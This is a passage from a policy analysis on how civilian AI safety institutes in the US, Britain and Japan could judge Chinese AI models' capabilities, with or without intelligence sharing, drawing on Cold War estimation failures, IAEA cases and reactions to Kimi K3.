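Agencies sometimes also publish a version for the public, such as the September 2026 advisory on copying, which Kelley (2026) covered in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

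### What the White House has ordered

President Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 divided the work of testing AI models among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, led voluntary unclassified tests. The NSA was responsible for classified tests of cyber skills, and the Energy Department for classified tests of nuclear risks. Biden also ordered a review of intelligence priorities within 90 days, but it was meant to improve knowledge of foreign spying on American AI and chip companies, not of how good foreign models are. The deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office and DeepSeek released R1. The memorandum also has a classified annex on adversaries' use of AI.

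A joint task force, known as TRAINS, followed in November 2024. The institute chaired it, and its members came from the NSA, the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, ten of the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. This gave the institute's staff regular contact with colleagues who work with secret intelligence. But its announced purpose was to develop tests and evaluate models together, not to share reports on foreign laboratories.

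The July 2025 AI Action Plan went further by naming CAISI in a recommendation to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". In the text that AGORA reproduces, CAISI's partners are the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office. CAISI can cite this recommendation to argue that it has a need to know. The recommendation has no deadline and no lead body, although many others in the plan begin with the name of the department in charge. It also leaves open whether CAISI should receive intelligence, help to analyse it or only contribute its own test results.

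A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading American models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA has a key role, and its deputy director would not name the participating companies, DiMolfetta reported. Early access to American models could indirectly help with assessing Chinese ones, because evaluators who see a dangerous skill early can use the capability lag to estimate when Chinese models will have it. But without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether it entitles CAISI to see the NSA's findings.

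The only publicly known measures are a task force for testing and a recommendation on intelligence. CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models show no sign of secret sources. CAISI may still receive regular classified briefings, but no outsider can confirm that the White House has carried out the recommendation.

### What Congress has added

Congress passes an intelligence authorisation act in most years and can use it to order the agencies to share information. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, includes a section on AI, but AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) summarises it as a set of rules for the agencies' own use of AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* likewise discusses how agencies should buy and check AI systems.

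A recommendation in a policy plan has less force than a law, and even a law may have no effect. In the same statement, the two intelligence committees complained that the DNI and the Pentagon had never set up the working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine that an earlier act required. The agencies had not answered repeated questions about it.

The Senate committee approved its bill for fiscal year 2027 by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026 and published the explanatory report in August. The most relevant change is a small one that would extend the DNI's duty to share intelligence beyond the intelligence agencies to other federal agencies "as the Director considers appropriate", according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. CAISI could benefit, but only if the Director chose to include it.

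The committee's summary of the bill's eleven-section AI chapter doesn't mention CAISI, but it does mention AI companies. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. To receive classified material, developers would need employees with clearances and a demonstrated need to know. The committee also wants leading AI vendors and researchers to get faster clearances, or one-time permission to read a particular secret. But it is uneasy about shortcuts too, and elsewhere in its report it demands yearly figures on everyone who gets access to secrets outside the normal vetting process.

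Industry has asked for this kind of sharing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from companies, government and research. The participants ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies. Some of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could gain from the recommendations. The companies' need also differs from CAISI's, because they want to know who is trying to break into their systems and CAISI would want to know what a rival has built.

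Two other parts of the Senate bill show what a stronger mandate would look like. One would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, with up to 25 staff, a senior liaison officer from each member agency, a common set of warning signs and a report to Congress within 180 days. The bill has no equivalent for warning of dangerous foreign AI. The other would require the DNI to identify which "United States agencies" would benefit from intelligence on foreign biological threats and send it to them. CAISI might qualify under that wording because it tests models for biological risks. But the committee's summary describes the recipients as elements of the intelligence community, which CAISI is not part of.

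The bill would create a fellowship that sends intelligence officers to technology companies and then brings them back. A similar fellowship at CAISI would address the problem of poorly written tear lines. The bill would also put a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, though such an office mainly protects a department from spies. It would also require an intelligence assessment before the department's export-control bureau licensed sales of AI technology.

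The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version in July. It would give the NSA's AI centre a larger legal role and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety, though the committee didn't name the recipients in its announcement. If Congress combined the two versions, the NSA would gain more than CAISI would.

### Britain and Japan

Britain's institute has closer ties to the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and the public on cyber defence, is part of GCHQ, so the same organisation collects secrets and writes for people without clearance. When ministers renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would build on the centre's expertise and work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. GCHQ and the institute are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research,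 announced in November 2024. The institute's first interim director came from GCHQ. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which also houses the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the body that uses all the agencies' reports to write assessments for the prime minister.

These links make it easier to pass on a warning, but they aren't evidence that anyone has passed one on about a Chinese model. UK AISI's published tests of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are based on the models themselves. Staff clearances may also limit what can be passed on. In 2024 and 2025, the institute's job advertisements usually preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, with higher clearance for some posts. That check is a lower level of clearance than British officials need for regular access to secret material.

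The cyber security centre's public assessments show what kind of findings based on secret intelligence can be made public. Its May 2025 report on AI and the cyber threat up to 2027 drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. The centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective. The report helps companies plan their defences, but it covers attackers' use of AI in general and doesn't estimate what any particular foreign laboratory has built.

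Japan's AI Safety Institute began in February 2024 as a joint government project. Its participants include the National Security Secretariat, the police, the Defence Ministry and the government's cyber security centre, as well as the economic and science ministries. Japan's 2013 secrecy law covers defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. A second law, in force since May 2025, extended security clearances to sensitive economic information and to people in private companies. A report on a foreign laboratory's chips or plans could fall under either law, depending on its contents.

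Japan is outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so it can't count on seeing what those countries share with each other. The Senate bill would direct the Director of National Intelligence to improve cooperation with partners in the Indo-Pacific. The Japanese institute didn't need secret information to test the GLM models. Taiwan's intelligence agency tests Chinese chatbots itself, so it doesn't have to pass secrets to a civilian institute for those tests.

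### What the public sees

Each year the Director of National Intelligence publishes an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment, the intelligence agencies' joint view of dangers to the United States. The 2025 edition, released two months after DeepSeek's R1, described a Chinese national strategy to become the world's "most influential AI power by 2030". This is useful evidence of intent, but the Chinese government had published much the same goal in 2017.

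In March 2026 the agencies gave AI much more space. They described it as a defining technology of the century, called China the most capable competitor and noted that armies had used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They attributed China's progress to its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. In the passages quoted there, the agencies named no laboratory and gave no threshold or date for a dangerous capability, so a network defender could not have used those passages as a warning.

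Tulsi Gabbard, the director at the time, gave senators one specific example, an August 2025 data-extortion operation that used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. It closely resembles a case Anthropic made public that month, so the example may have come from a company's logs rather than from a spy. Defense One calls the operation China-run, but Anthropic described the attacker only as a cybercriminal.

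On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, which had investigated DeepSeek, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began in April with letters to companies and examined the models' origins, training and users (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, explained how they had built Chinese models into their products. The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex.

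The public evidence on capability came from other sources. In the foreword, the two chairmen rely on NIST's judgement that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and on a comparison with Mythos Preview by "an American frontier AI developer". That developer is Anthropic, and omitting its name also hid from readers that a competitor had made the comparison. The chairmen's example of real harm is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn, for which they cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

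The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cyber security. But they also report that GLM-5.3 matched a five-month-old model, and Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. The stronger argument is that even a six-month lag may not protect anyone when the model is free to download.

The published report has an annex of no more than a page on whether Zhipu works with the Chinese military's cyber force, the question that secret intelligence could best answer. The committees also found that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. CAISI would be the obvious body to test for such differences if the classified briefings contained examples, but readers of the public version can't tell whether CAISI received any.

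### The nuclear laboratories

American scientists have helped interpret foreign weapons programmes since the start of the Cold War. On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force weather aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific. The air force needed bomb designers and chemists to interpret the sample. Radiochemists at Los Alamos and elsewhere showed that it came from a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to the end of August. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

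The government later made the arrangement permanent. In 1965 Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, set up a group, later known as Z Division, under an agreement with the CIA to analyse foreign nuclear programmes. Its scientists already had clearances and secure buildings because their work was secret, and they could compare a foreign design with ones they had built and tested. They worked with the underlying evidence, so they didn't have to rely on tear lines. Today the Energy Department has its own intelligence office, which is part of the intelligence community and draws on the laboratories' experts.

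Access of this kind lets technical experts challenge other analysts' judgements, but it does not ensure that others accept theirs. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists from the Energy Department's laboratories pointed out that the tubes were a poor fit for centrifuges and matched a rocket that Iraq already made. Most agencies sided with the CIA in the October 2002 estimate, which recorded the Energy Department's dissent. After the invasion, a presidential commission concluded that the specialists had been right about the tubes.

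CAISI lacks most of what made this arrangement possible. It grew out of a civilian standards agency, and the technology it tests is largely unclassified. It already works with the national laboratories on the testing task force and could borrow their secure rooms and cleared scientists, but that might bring new restrictions. The House bill would cut off intelligence money to the laboratories unless they denied entry to all foreign nationals from China, Russia, Iran and other countries of concern. Such a rule would hurt AI research, where much of the talent is Chinese.

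### The nuclear inspectors and other countries' secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, is a closer match for a civilian institute because it has no spies of its own. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, and chemical analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The United States then provided satellite pictures of what looked like two hidden waste stores. The agency showed them to its governing board in February 1993 and demanded access.

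North Korea called the sites military, objected to the use of a hostile country's intelligence and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got the samples they wanted from the stores. But their own measurements had already shown that the declaration was wrong, so their case did not depend on trusting the Americans.

Iran was a harder case because for years the main evidence was documents. From 2005 the United States gave the agency material, reportedly from a smuggled laptop, on work with explosives and on fitting a warhead to a missile. Iran called the documents forgeries and noted that they lacked official stamps and secrecy markings. The inspectors could not easily answer these objections. Their May 2008 report recorded that they had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. The supplying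 countries' protection of their sources kept Iran from examining the evidence.

The suspicion of forgery was reasonable. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had received documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and its staff found within weeks that the documents were fake. One letter had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office years earlier.

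With Iran, the agency looked for agreement between independent sources. By November 2011 it had information from more than ten countries, along with interviews and its own findings, and judged this information "overall, credible". Iran accepted that some details in the documents were accurate but said the work had civilian or conventional military purposes. In December 2015, ten years after the first American briefings, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

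A later case went faster because the inspectors could take samples. In 2018 Israel named a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. The agency sampled the site in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, which gave it evidence that didn't depend on Israel's word.

CAISI could treat a tip about a Chinese model in the same way once the weights are public. If an agency reported that GLM-5.3's successor had a hidden weakness or an unusual skill, CAISI could test for it and publish a result that others could repeat. Before the release, CAISI would be in the same position as the inspectors with the laptop documents, unable to enter the site and check the claim. The IAEA can at least demand access under treaties, but no Chinese laboratory has to admit CAISI. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, an evaluator also can't spend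 ten years deciding whether a document is genuine.

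## Why estimates of a rival's progress go wrong

Even an evaluator who could read every secret report might misjudge a rival. In the 1940s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to get its first atomic bomb nearly four years later than it did. A decade later, they estimated that the Soviet Union had several times as many long-range missiles as it actually had.

### Four errors, and what testing can fix

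Estimates of a rival's progress go wrong for four main reasons. Evidence is missing, analysts misread the evidence they have, they count the same evidence twice, or somebody wants a particular answer.

Better testing supplies missing evidence only about models that testers can reach, so it won't help with an unreleased successor to GLM-5.3.

Testing a rival's models is the most effective way to avoid misreading its progress. CAISI, for example, corrected DeepSeek's account of V4 Pro by testing the model. But testers can misread their own results, as Japan's institute nearly did with GLM-5.3, and benchmark results don't show why a laboratory has ordered 10,000 chips.

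Once a rival model's weights can be downloaded, analysts can test the model themselves and check whether three similar reports about it were true, without relying on any informant. Until then, the only way to avoid counting the same information twice is to trace each report to its origin.

Testing is least useful against political pressure. Choosing benchmarks in advance helps, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can't control which results a minister quotes, and it can't publish if the White House tells it not to.

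### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946, the CIA first estimated that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, it told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes the estimates as becoming "more precise but less accurate". The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test about three weeks later. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date in a paper, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

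The analysts, mostly nuclear physicists and engineers, lacked much of the evidence they needed. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but by March 1948 CIA officers abroad reported that no useful scientific information was coming out. The analysts therefore relied on what they could estimate, above all the supply of uranium, and on how long each step had taken in the United States, Britain and Canada. The American timetable was a poor guide because the Soviet Union had spies in the American project, had captured German scientists, and knew for certain that a bomb would work.

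The analysts also misread good evidence. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only large-scale use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make 60 tons of metal. At that rate, the roughly 2,700 tons of Soviet uranium that the CIA knew of would have run out in less than four years. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could not sustain so large a programme, but it was mining deposits in the Urals that they didn't know about.

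They made a similar mistake about export controls. In March 1948 they assumed that Western restrictions were working and that Soviet plants were short of equipment. Steury thinks this assumption probably helped push the expected date to 1953. An analyst who assumes that chip controls are holding back a Chinese laboratory could make the same mistake.

A year later the evidence was better but still ambiguous. Commenting on the July 1949 estimate, a State Department official noted signs of a finished plutonium extraction plant, but added that the evidence might have been misread or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written after the Soviet test, worked backwards from the explosion and concluded that a reactor must have been producing plutonium since about October 1948.

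The estimate was wrong even though it was meant to be cautious. According to the same State Department note, military planners used these figures and preferred to be safe, so the estimate was based on the Soviets solving their remaining problems fairly quickly. Even so, the earliest date given was mid-1950.

Agreement among agencies also did not make the estimate more reliable. The State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission all endorsed the 1948 memorandum. British intelligence forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, also based mainly on the shortage of uranium. By 1949 the CIA and the British were working out the Soviet mining figures together, so their agreement on those figures was not independent confirmation.

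The Soviet case differs from AI because the Soviet Union published nothing that a foreign scientist could test, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it. A shortage of chips also limits a rival less than a shortage of uranium does, since a laboratory can design a model that needs less computing, as DeepSeek did with V3. The comparison holds better for unreleased models, where analysts again have to reason from supplies and from American experience.

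### The missile gap

In August 1958 the American intelligence agencies wrote in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen these numbers arbitrarily, to illustrate what Soviet industry could produce, and were not predicting stockpiles. A reader who missed the footnote could have mistaken the numbers for a forecast.

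The agencies made a forecast in February 1960, in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and revised it that August in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record the August figures for mid-1961. After satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their numbers sharply in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

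| Date of estimate | Agency | Missiles on launchers, 1961 | Missiles on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |

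Judged by the joint estimate of September 1961, the February 1960 forecast was between 6 and 20 times too high.

The Air Force, which would have received much of the money for new American missiles, consistently gave the highest figures for 1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for that money, gave the lowest. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird that the CIA published with the records, connects the services' positions with their budgets. Self-interest explains why the services disagreed better than it explains why even the Army's and Navy's figures were too high. The State Department bought no missiles, yet in February 1960 it leaned towards the upper end of the range for 1961.

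In August 1960 none of the agencies could positively identify an operational Soviet missile launch site, so they reasoned partly from what Soviet planners would probably want and how many missiles an attack on American bases would need. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find sites was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Satellite evidence later supported his objection.

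Soviet boasting made the problem worse. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles. In two papers that year, one for the White House, CIA analysts accepted as fact that mass production had begun. A reader could easily have taken the papers as confirmation of his claim.

Satellites could settle the argument about Soviet missiles because launch sites were large, stayed where they were and took 18 months or more to build. Photographing every possible site would have proved that there were few missiles. A model can't be photographed, and one copy is enough to cause harm, so testing every published Chinese model would not prove that no laboratory has a stronger one. Claims about a published model are easier to check than claims about missiles were. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could test one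 of Khrushchev's missiles, but CAISI and others checked Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.3 within weeks of getting the weights.

### Counting one source twice

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory holds a dangerous unreleased model. An informant then reports that it does. The informant would make this report 40% of the time if the model existed and 10% of the time if it didn't, so the report is four times likelier if the model exists. The rule for updating is

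new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the model exists ÷ chance of the report if it doesn't)

The old odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by four gives 0.44, which is a probability of 31%.

The same calculation can be done with 1,000 imaginary laboratories, 100 of which have such a model. The informant correctly reports that 40 of those 100 have one, and wrongly reports that 90 of the other 900 do. Only 40 of the 130 reports, or 31%, are true.

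A second agency now sends a similar report. If its informant is just as reliable and independent of the first, the second report will arrive in 16 of the 40 true cases and 9 of the 90 false ones, which raises the probability to 16 out of 25, or 64%. But if both agencies are listening to the same person, the second report will arrive in all 130 cases and the probability will stay at 31%. An analyst who treats those reports as independent will double the probability without any new evidence, and a third copy would raise the mistaken figure to 88%.

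Many real reports are partly independent. For example, two engineers may have read the same internal memo, but only one has seen the model. If the second report is twice as likely when the model exists as when it doesn't, rather than four times, the probability that the model exists is 47%.

The mistake matters most when the decision is close. Acting makes sense when

probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

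If a missed danger would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10% and either figure justifies acting. If the two would be equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and only the mistaken 64% justifies acting. Planners who want to be safe should lower the threshold and leave the probability alone. If analysts have already raised the probability to be safe, much as they adjusted the dates in the 1949 estimate, planners may add a second margin without knowing it.

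News coverage of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how several reports can come from one person's statement. *White House* (Stan, 2026), a story published in The Next Web on 23 July 2026, reported that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, according to White House official Michael Kratsios. ChinaTechNews carried the same story as *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The story cites Bloomberg, which was reporting a post by Kratsios on X. A search would turn up at least three articles and the post, all based on his statement.

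Secrecy makes such chains harder to find. Checking whether independent sources agree, as the IAEA did with Iran, works only if the reader can tell whether the sources are independent. If the NSA and the CIA each send CAISI a tear line that cites only "credible reporting", CAISI can't tell whether both reports came from the same engineer. The agencies could solve this without naming anyone by telling CAISI whether the two reports share an origin.

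### Who gains from which estimate

Officials who run export controls look successful if China is behind, while people who want more spending have a stronger case if China is close. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said that Americans should always assume China's best AI is "behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). His commission had proposed a national programme to build human-level AI, which he said would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. His assumption is a sensible precaution because laboratories do hold unreleased models, but it is useless as an estimate because no Chinese model, however weak, could count against it.

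An American AI company has reason to describe a rival as close when asking Washington for chip controls or lighter regulation, and as far behind when selling its own product. Nvidia has reason to play down smuggling because it wants to keep selling chips. Legislators get more attention for an investigation if the threat looks serious, and an opposition party can blame the government for a gap. Opponents of the Eisenhower administration used leaked estimates this way during the missile gap.

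### What people said about Kimi K3

Reactions to Kimi K3 illustrate these incentives. On 17 July, a day after Moonshot released the model, Constantin (2026) collected three of them in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*. David Sacks, the adviser in the title, said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, questioned a trillion dollars of American spending. Hardly anyone could have studied K3 closely by then, and a model's test scores don't show whether regulation, immigration policy or wasted money let it catch up.

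Kratsios was more specific five days later, when he accused Moonshot of using banned chips and copying Anthropic's Fable model. He did not call K3 weak, which suggests that officials do not always play down Chinese models to make export controls look effective. His accusation offered an explanation for K3's strength that also protected the policy. If K3 was good because Moonshot had evaded the rules, then the rules needed better enforcement and had not simply failed.

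The accusation may still be true. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the copying and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. But the researchers could judge only public information, which didn't include Anthropic's logs. Stan noted that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House, but Nvidia also has an interest.

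The size of the gap was just as disputed. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its top place in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with six as the best guess. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking.

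Much of this disagreement is about which skill to measure and when. K3 ranked third in the world in July on one widely used index, but by mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released new models, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported. Someone could make China look close by quoting the July ranking, or distant by quoting the hacking results, without saying anything false.

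People with opposite aims also had reasons to call K3 strong. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought Washington feared losing its technological monopoly. A strong K3 supported that argument, and it also supported the case of Americans who wanted to ban Chinese models. The agreement between the two sides is therefore poor evidence that K3 had caught up.

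### Keeping analysts apart from builders

As a remedy, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a separate office to track China's progress. The proposal assumes that the US government has taken over the development of human-level AI and runs it as a single project. The office would monitor the electricity use of data centres, the effect of export controls, chip smuggling and the most important researchers. It would also plan for crises, including one in which China reached human-level AI first.

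The office would be strictly separate from the teams building the AI, because builders who want to go faster or get a larger budget have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. A false belief in a close race could similarly lead an AI project to skip safety work.

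The main objection to separation is the loss of technical skill. The people best able to interpret a Chinese training method are often those building similar models, and an analyst who leaves a leading laboratory will soon be out of date. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses this problem for another proposed team, which would measure the project's own risks. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them, but it did not recommend separating the staff because it thought communication would suffer. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separating them anyway, and suggests weekly meetings to share knowledge.

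The Cold War cases partly support each side. Air Force intelligence belonged to the service that wanted the missiles, and its forecasts for 1963 were the worst. The CIA was outside the armed services and did better, but its 1960 forecast for the following year was at least six times too high. Separation from the services can remove a motive to exaggerate without supplying the missing evidence. The CIA office that misjudged the Soviet bomb had also cut itself off from much of the defence and foreign policy establishment, and Burr describes its analysts as disengaged from scientific intelligence.

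A reasonable compromise would give the tracking office its own budget and the final say on its estimates. Builders would work there on loan and could add written dissents. These dissents would need to be prominent to be useful, since the Army's correct objection in 1960 was in a footnote, where it was easy to miss.

CAISI doesn't build models, so it already has the separation that Hastings-Woodhouse wants. However, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls and promotes American industry. A tracking office needs to be independent not only of engineers but also of officials whose policies will look better or worse depending on its estimates.

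### The view from Beijing

China's security officials, like American officials who call Chinese models "adversary" AI, reason from what a rival's models can do to what the rival might do with them. In an article published on 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen described a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

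Chen's ministry has its own reasons to stress the danger. It is responsible for state security, and the first of his six risks was AI's threat to China's political system. He also criticised foreign export controls and closed models, which fits Beijing's promotion of Chinese open-weight models abroad. He did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

Chen's warning about capability was still reasonable, since UK AISI had found a large jump in Mythos Preview's hacking skill. But Chinese evaluators can't download Mythos, so he probably relied on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Western testers had published. If so, an American official who cited his article as confirmation of how dangerous the models are would be counting those publications twice.

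## Whether an institute can judge foreign capability without intelligence

A civilian institute can examine most Chinese models directly, whereas China's security minister could not download Mythos. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI listed two sources, neither of them secret: its own tests and the developer's published scores.

### The case for yes

The argument that an institute can manage without secret intelligence has four premises:

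1. The public mainly needs warning of models that can reach it, meaning models that people outside the laboratory and its government can use.
2. Such models arrive when their developers release them.
3. An institute can test a released model.
4. The tests leave defenders time to act.

If all four are true, an institute can give the public the warnings it mainly needs without learning any secrets. Anyone who disputes this conclusion has to reject at least one of the four.

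The claim about time looks weakest, since nearly every assessment of a Chinese open-weight model came out after the weights were released. Its best support is that Chinese models lag American ones by months, so American models show in advance what Chinese ones will be able to do.

According to Fasano and colleagues, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected other models to become as skilled at building exploits. Defenders with early access used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anyone who took the announcement as a warning had about four months to prepare before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

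A forecast based on the lag would have been inexact. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so an evaluator who used that figure in April would have expected a match in October at the earliest, over a month too late. On the broader index of cyber ability that Barry describes, however, GLM-5.3 had reached only the level of closed models from early 2026 and had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview. Older estimates would have been too vague to plan with. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report that put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task.

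### Models that the public never sees

A state can use a model against foreigners without releasing it. CNAS argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the party's requests. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to help the intelligence services, and the rules on AI services give officials access to training data and model parameters. Hackers working for the Chinese state could therefore have a model before anyone abroad can test it. But these laws show only what officials may demand, and CNAS acknowledges that practical difficulties slow the army's adoption of commercial technology.

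A supporter of the argument can reply that most people protect themselves the same way no matter who attacks them. A hospital installs the same software updates against a criminal gang as against an army unit. Defenders can also learn which skills to prepare for from leading American models, even if the Chinese model stays secret.

This reply works for hospitals and software companies, but not for a government that must decide whether to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare its forces, because those decisions depend on who has the model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a possible future in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They think this arrangement could stay stable only if each country could see the others' progress clearly. An institute that tests models after release could not give countries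 that information.

### If Beijing restricts releases

China could also stop the releases that the argument depends on. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, describes meetings where the Ministry of Commerce discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. People familiar with the talks said the discussions covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed a graded system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, but the state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or confine them to domestic use.

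The draft rules of 16 October were milder. China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. The business news site Caixin (财新网, 2026) reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* that the controls would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but that developers who publish such a model openly would get automatic permission. Foreigners could also keep using controlled models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Institutes could therefore keep testing Chinese models both as downloads and as services.

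The rules would still make it easier for Beijing to stop open releases later. Exporters must already register certain transfers in advance while the ministry consults, naming the technology, the recipient and the purpose. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-affiliated account's statement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly. The ministry therefore probably learns of some open releases before any foreign institute does, and it could replace automatic permission with a review.

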